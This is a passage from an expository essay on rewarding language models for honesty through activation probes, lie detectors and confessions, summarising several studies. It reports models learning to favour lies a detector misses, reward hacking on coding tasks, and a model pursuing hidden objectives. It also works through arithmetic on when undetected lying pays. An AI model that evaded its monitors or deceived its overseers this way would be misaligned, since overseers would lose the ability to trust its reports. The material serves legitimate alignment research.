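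Redwood Research describes a more drastic experiment, the "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training inside a sealed environment and watch what it does. A model that wants only a high score on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum. A model that values honesty for its own sake has no such reason to, and might even leave its training unchanged. But the model has to believe the offer, and it may well suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train the behavior away. If they do train on the results, a reward-seeking model may simply learn to distrust the next offer.

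## Language models rewarded for inner states or self-reports

A grader who sees only what a model wrote often can't tell a lie from an honest mistake. But developers can also examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can often find patterns in these numbers that correspond to an idea, such as a claim being false, and a trainer could base part of the reward on those patterns. A trainer could also ask the model what it did and reward it for a truthful account.

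### From activations to a reward

The usual tool is a probe, a small formula or network that turns activations into a score. To build a lie detector, researchers collect truthful and deceptive answers, record the activations that go with each, and find the weights that best separate the two groups. In the simplest kind of probe,

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), with z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

where a₁, a₂ and so on are activations, w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, and b is a constant. Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 1, and b were −1. Then z would be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, giving a score of 0.73. If the probe is well calibrated, about 73 percent of answers with this score are lies. Real probes use thousands of activations.

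The trainer can then subtract the score from the ordinary reward:

reward = task score − λ × probe score

where λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 2, a lie with a task score of 1 and a probe score of 0.73 earns −0.46. A less impressive true answer with a task score of 0.6 and a probe score of 0.05 earns 0.50. This works like the cost on a mismatch between belief and report, but with the probe's estimate in place of the mismatch itself.

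*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay from February 2026, argues that some goals may be much easier to specify using a model's internals. Its examples include whether the model acted for the right reasons and whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

### Probes that reward corrections

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that models make up. The researchers trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked a sample of Gemma's claims by searching the web, and the researchers trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. During Gemma's training, two probes found factual claims in its answers and estimated whether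 each was false. When they flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and Gemma's reward was this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

The finished system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims without help. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The unaided model made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

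The reward depended only indirectly on Gemma's inner state. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma while it read the trained model's text. Two models that wrote the same correction would therefore have received the same reward, whatever each believed. Strictly speaking, this is an external reward, although the copy that read the text was very similar to the model that wrote it. The copy can substitute for the trained model only if both represent claims in the same way. They apparently did, because the reward probes worked about equally well on the trained model's own activations. In an article with the same title, Goodfire concludes that changing the model's behavior was far easier than changing its representations.

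The experiment was also more about accuracy than honesty. Gemini checked claims against the web, so a sincere mistake counted against Gemma as much as a guess presented as fact. But a probe can detect a false claim only if the activations contain some sign that it is false, so it may catch uncertain guesses more often than confident mistakes. That would bring the reward somewhat closer to the honesty norm.

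A probe that predicts accurately can still be a bad reward. In the Stanford student project *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that a simple probe could identify a small model's correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly. When they added the probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

### Lie detectors in training

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a case where lying is rewarded unless a detector catches it. They built about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

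They trained a probe on 5 percent of the conversations and used it to help label the rest. They assumed that cheap reviewers prefer a deceptive answer unless the probe flags it, in which case a more careful reviewer checks it. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the probe catches a fraction t of lies, a model that lies without regard to the probe earns on average

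2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

which is better than telling the truth only if t is below one third. But a model that can tell which lies will escape does better by lying whenever it can, even if the probe catches nearly everything else. This is the same incentive the speaker in the die case has when a light in the corridor shows whether the inspector is on duty.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. In DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of answers rather than its own. The table gives three typical results.

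| Method | Lies the detector caught during labeling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With a detector that catches 57 percent of lies, a model that lied indiscriminately would receive an average reward of only 0.29, compared with 1 for telling the truth. The model in the second row must therefore have learned to favor lies the detector would miss, and Cundy and Gleave confirmed that such models nearly always evaded the detector used in training. Under GRPO, deception jumped above 85 percent once the detector caught fewer than about three quarters of lies, while under DPO it stayed below 25 percent at realistic detection rates.

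Honesty also depended on how far the model could move from its starting point during training. GRPO penalizes the model for departing from a reference model, which here was mostly honest. When the detector caught about 70 percent of lies, a weak penalty led to about 90 percent undetected lies, while a strong penalty brought deception close to zero. When the detector caught about 90 percent of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

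These results fit the conditions under which Byrnes's argument should hold. DPO limits the model's search for lies the detector would miss, a strong penalty keeps the model near its old habits, and an accurate detector leaves few such lies to find. Giving the model a more accurate reward generally led to more deception, as Byrnes would expect. So the honest models had not necessarily come to care about honesty, and some may have been honest only because they couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss. Llama had also been trained in honesty before the experiment, so the results are mainly evidence about whether an honest habit survives, and less about whether this kind of reward could create one.

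Cundy and Gleave's experiment measured a limited kind of honesty. They counted an answer as deceptive if it contradicted the information in the conversation, even if the model had misread that information and answered in good faith.

Training against a monitor can make it less informative, so Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping another monitor out of training as a check. Some researchers would keep all such tools out of training. But the essay on using model internals argues that every kind of training optimizes an imperfect measure of what developers want, and that only experiments can show whether internal measures become unreliable more easily than others.

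### The objection one level down

Byrnes argues that external rewards teach a learner not to get caught. A reader replied that this argument seems to apply to any imperfect inner-state reward too. A trainer who uses a detector to reward sincerity is rewarding whatever the detector classifies as sincere. The reward would still amount to "follow the rules unless you can get away with it", but getting away with it would now include producing the inner signs of sincerity without being sincere. The reader still thought inner-state rewards were an improvement.

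In the die case, suppose a brain scanner replaces the inspector and detects 30 percent of insincere reports, each of which then costs the speaker 5 francs. A speaker who lies for an extra franc without knowing what the scanner will detect loses an average of 0.5 francs per lie, as with the inspector. A speaker who knows which lies the scanner misses gains a franc from each one. Measuring sincerity unreliably therefore gives the same incentives as occasionally checking something other than sincerity. The scanner improves on the inspector only if its errors are harder to predict or exploit than the inspector's absences.

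Byrnes partly agreed, but replied that his pessimistic argument also applies to at least some inner-state rewards, such as the curiosity drive. Curiosity rewards an inner state that has nothing to do with honesty, and it may even encourage lying. A first lie is novel to a speaker who has always told the truth, so curiosity gives the speaker a reason to try lying and find out that some lies are safe. A reward that depends on inner states therefore has to depend on the relevant ones and measure them well enough.

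Even a perfect scanner couldn't ensure accurate reports if the reward depends on whether belief and report match. A speaker can get a match by reporting what they believe or by coming to believe what they would like to report. Someone who glances at a 3 and lets themselves see a 5 would pass the scan and collect the extra francs. They wouldn't be lying by the traditional definition, but their reports would be unreliable.

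Byrnes's later essay, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026), suggests one way to limit both problems. He thinks that rewarding a language model on the basis of its internals is almost certainly a very bad idea unless the tools for reading them become far better. He bases a safer version on the human brain, where he believes social rewards already respond to what a person thinks about others. In his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs to predict events better and desires in response to reward. The reward can therefore depend on a belief without directly changing it, so wanting a die to land on 5 would not by itself make a person see a 5.

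A few days after publishing the essay, Byrnes added a note saying this was too simple. If a learner happens to think of a deception that the detector misses, the reward will encourage the learner to repeat it, even though the reward didn't create the idea. So the problem of undetected violations remains in a weaker form. He also accepts that human social rewards often fail, and concludes only that the approach isn't obviously doomed.

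### Paying for confessions

Researchers can ask a model about its own conduct without using a probe, but whether an ordinary model answers truthfully can depend on luck. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen model to admit when it had failed to solve an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained 20 copies of this model separately, with a reward that depended only on whether the model solved the puzzle. The resulting models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. Half of them admitted more failures than the starting model, and half admitted fewer.

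The results were similar for a polite phrase. When training included "Thanks for the question" but gave no rule for when to use it, some retrained models never used the phrase and others used it 90 percent of the time. When a marker in the prompt showed whether to use it, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. So the reward had left the models' admissions of failure largely to chance, rather than consistently teaching the models to hide their failures. This suggests that a developer who wants reliable admissions needs to train for them.

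When a model fails and says so, a low score for the whole response can discourage the admission along with the mistake. In a small test with three pairs of training runs, Feng and colleagues kept the low score from penalizing the admission, and the admission rate rose by an average of 19 percentage points.

OpenAI has trained models to confess in a way that addresses this problem. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), which describes a different method for getting models to reveal what they know, OpenAI's models first answered and then wrote a separate confession. The reward for an honest confession didn't depend on how well the model had done the task. The trained models seldom failed to report misbehavior.

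Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 by cheating on a task and would lose it by confessing. It then has a reason to deny cheating whenever the judge is unlikely to find out. If the confession is rewarded separately from the task, the model keeps the 1 and earns another 1 for a confession that the judge considers honest. A successful denial could earn the same total but no more, so any chance of discovery makes confessing the better choice. The incentive to lie could return if the judge sometimes rejected true confessions, or if developers used confessions to train the cheating away and the model understood this and wanted to keep cheating.

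Confessions don't necessarily improve the behavior they describe. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer had been correct. The model learned by imitating these examples, without reward. The researchers then gave it a task with instructions to keep secret, such as booking only American Airlines flights although they cost far more. When they later asked whether it had a hidden objective, the original model always denied it, while the trained model nearly always admitted it. When the trained model had no hidden objective, it falsely confessed to one at most 1 percent of the time.

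The trained model learned to tell the truth about what it was doing, but it still pursued its secret objectives about as successfully as before. Learning to follow a norm about honest speech therefore didn't lead it to follow norms about its other behavior. Its confessions also mostly reflected what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded, so they didn't depend on close observation of its own actions.

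Another option is to penalize a model according to its own report of cheating. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compares this with a penalty from a trained detector in reinforcement learning on code. Under ordinary training, only 3 to 6 percent of attempts on new problems were honest solutions that passed hidden tests. With strong enough penalties of either kind, the figure rose to 16 to 18 percent. In longer runs, cheating fell to about 1 percent under both penalties. But the self-report penalty also fell on honest solutions, which received an average cheating score of 0.30 from self-reports, compared with 0.007 from the detector. Penalizing a model for admitting misconduct could also encourage false denials, which separate rewards for confession are meant to avoid.

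### When a self-report is evidence

A judge who rewards a model for saying "I meant what I said" can't see whether the statement is true, so the model can learn to say it in situations where judges accept it. Rewarding confessions works best when the judge can check them against other evidence, such as a log showing that the model altered a test. Motives and beliefs usually leave no such record. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which studies how confident models say they are when they deceive, acknowledges that a reported belief doesn't establish what the model believes.

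Models can also confess to things that aren't true. In tests described in *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four traits it had never been trained to have, such as inventing citations, in 17.5 to 20 percent of answers to relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 percent. If one model in ten had a trait and those models admitted it 80 percent of the time, only 31 percent of confessions would be true if the others falsely confessed 20 percent of the time. With a false confession rate of 2.5 percent, 78 percent of confessions would be true.

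Accuracy isn't enough to show introspection either, since a model might correctly describe itself as a neural network because its training text said so. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also requires a report to be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state it describes changed. The state must influence the report internally, so a model that notices something odd in its own earlier text and infers a cause doesn't qualify. The report must also come from the model's representation of its state, rather than directly from the state, as it might if an impulse to say "love" simply produced the word. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise argues that some apparently introspective reports only imitate how people talk about themselves.

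Researchers test whether a model's self-reports reflect its internal states by changing its activations but not the visible text. *Latent Introspection* (2026) added a concept's activation pattern during the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking the model about it. The transcript was the same either way, so any better-than-chance accuracy had to come from the model's hidden states. Under some prompts, the answers carried information about whether a concept had been added, and which one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports such a change and where it says the change occurred.

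Another test checks whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider does. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models wrote sentences at different levels of randomness, then judged which level had produced each one. Other models judged the same sentences from the same visible information. A model with special access to its own state should do better than the others. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the evidence for such access is mixed. For example, a model's statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

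Goodfire's experiment also shows that a model's activations can contain useful information that its self-reports leave out. When the researchers chose the best of 256 corrections for each false claim, probes on Gemma's activations outperformed Gemma's own written ratings by nearly 15 percentage points.

A report of sincerity would need to pass the same kinds of test. Suppose a model says in a conversation that a machine failed at noon. Researchers could ask the model whether it believed what it said, then repeat the test with only its internal representation of the failure time changed. If the model answers yes both times, it may only be saying what honest speakers usually say. If its answer changes with the representation, the report is at least connected to the belief. Because the researchers would know which belief they had planted, they could also reward accurate answers and then test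 whether the accuracy extends to beliefs they hadn't planted.
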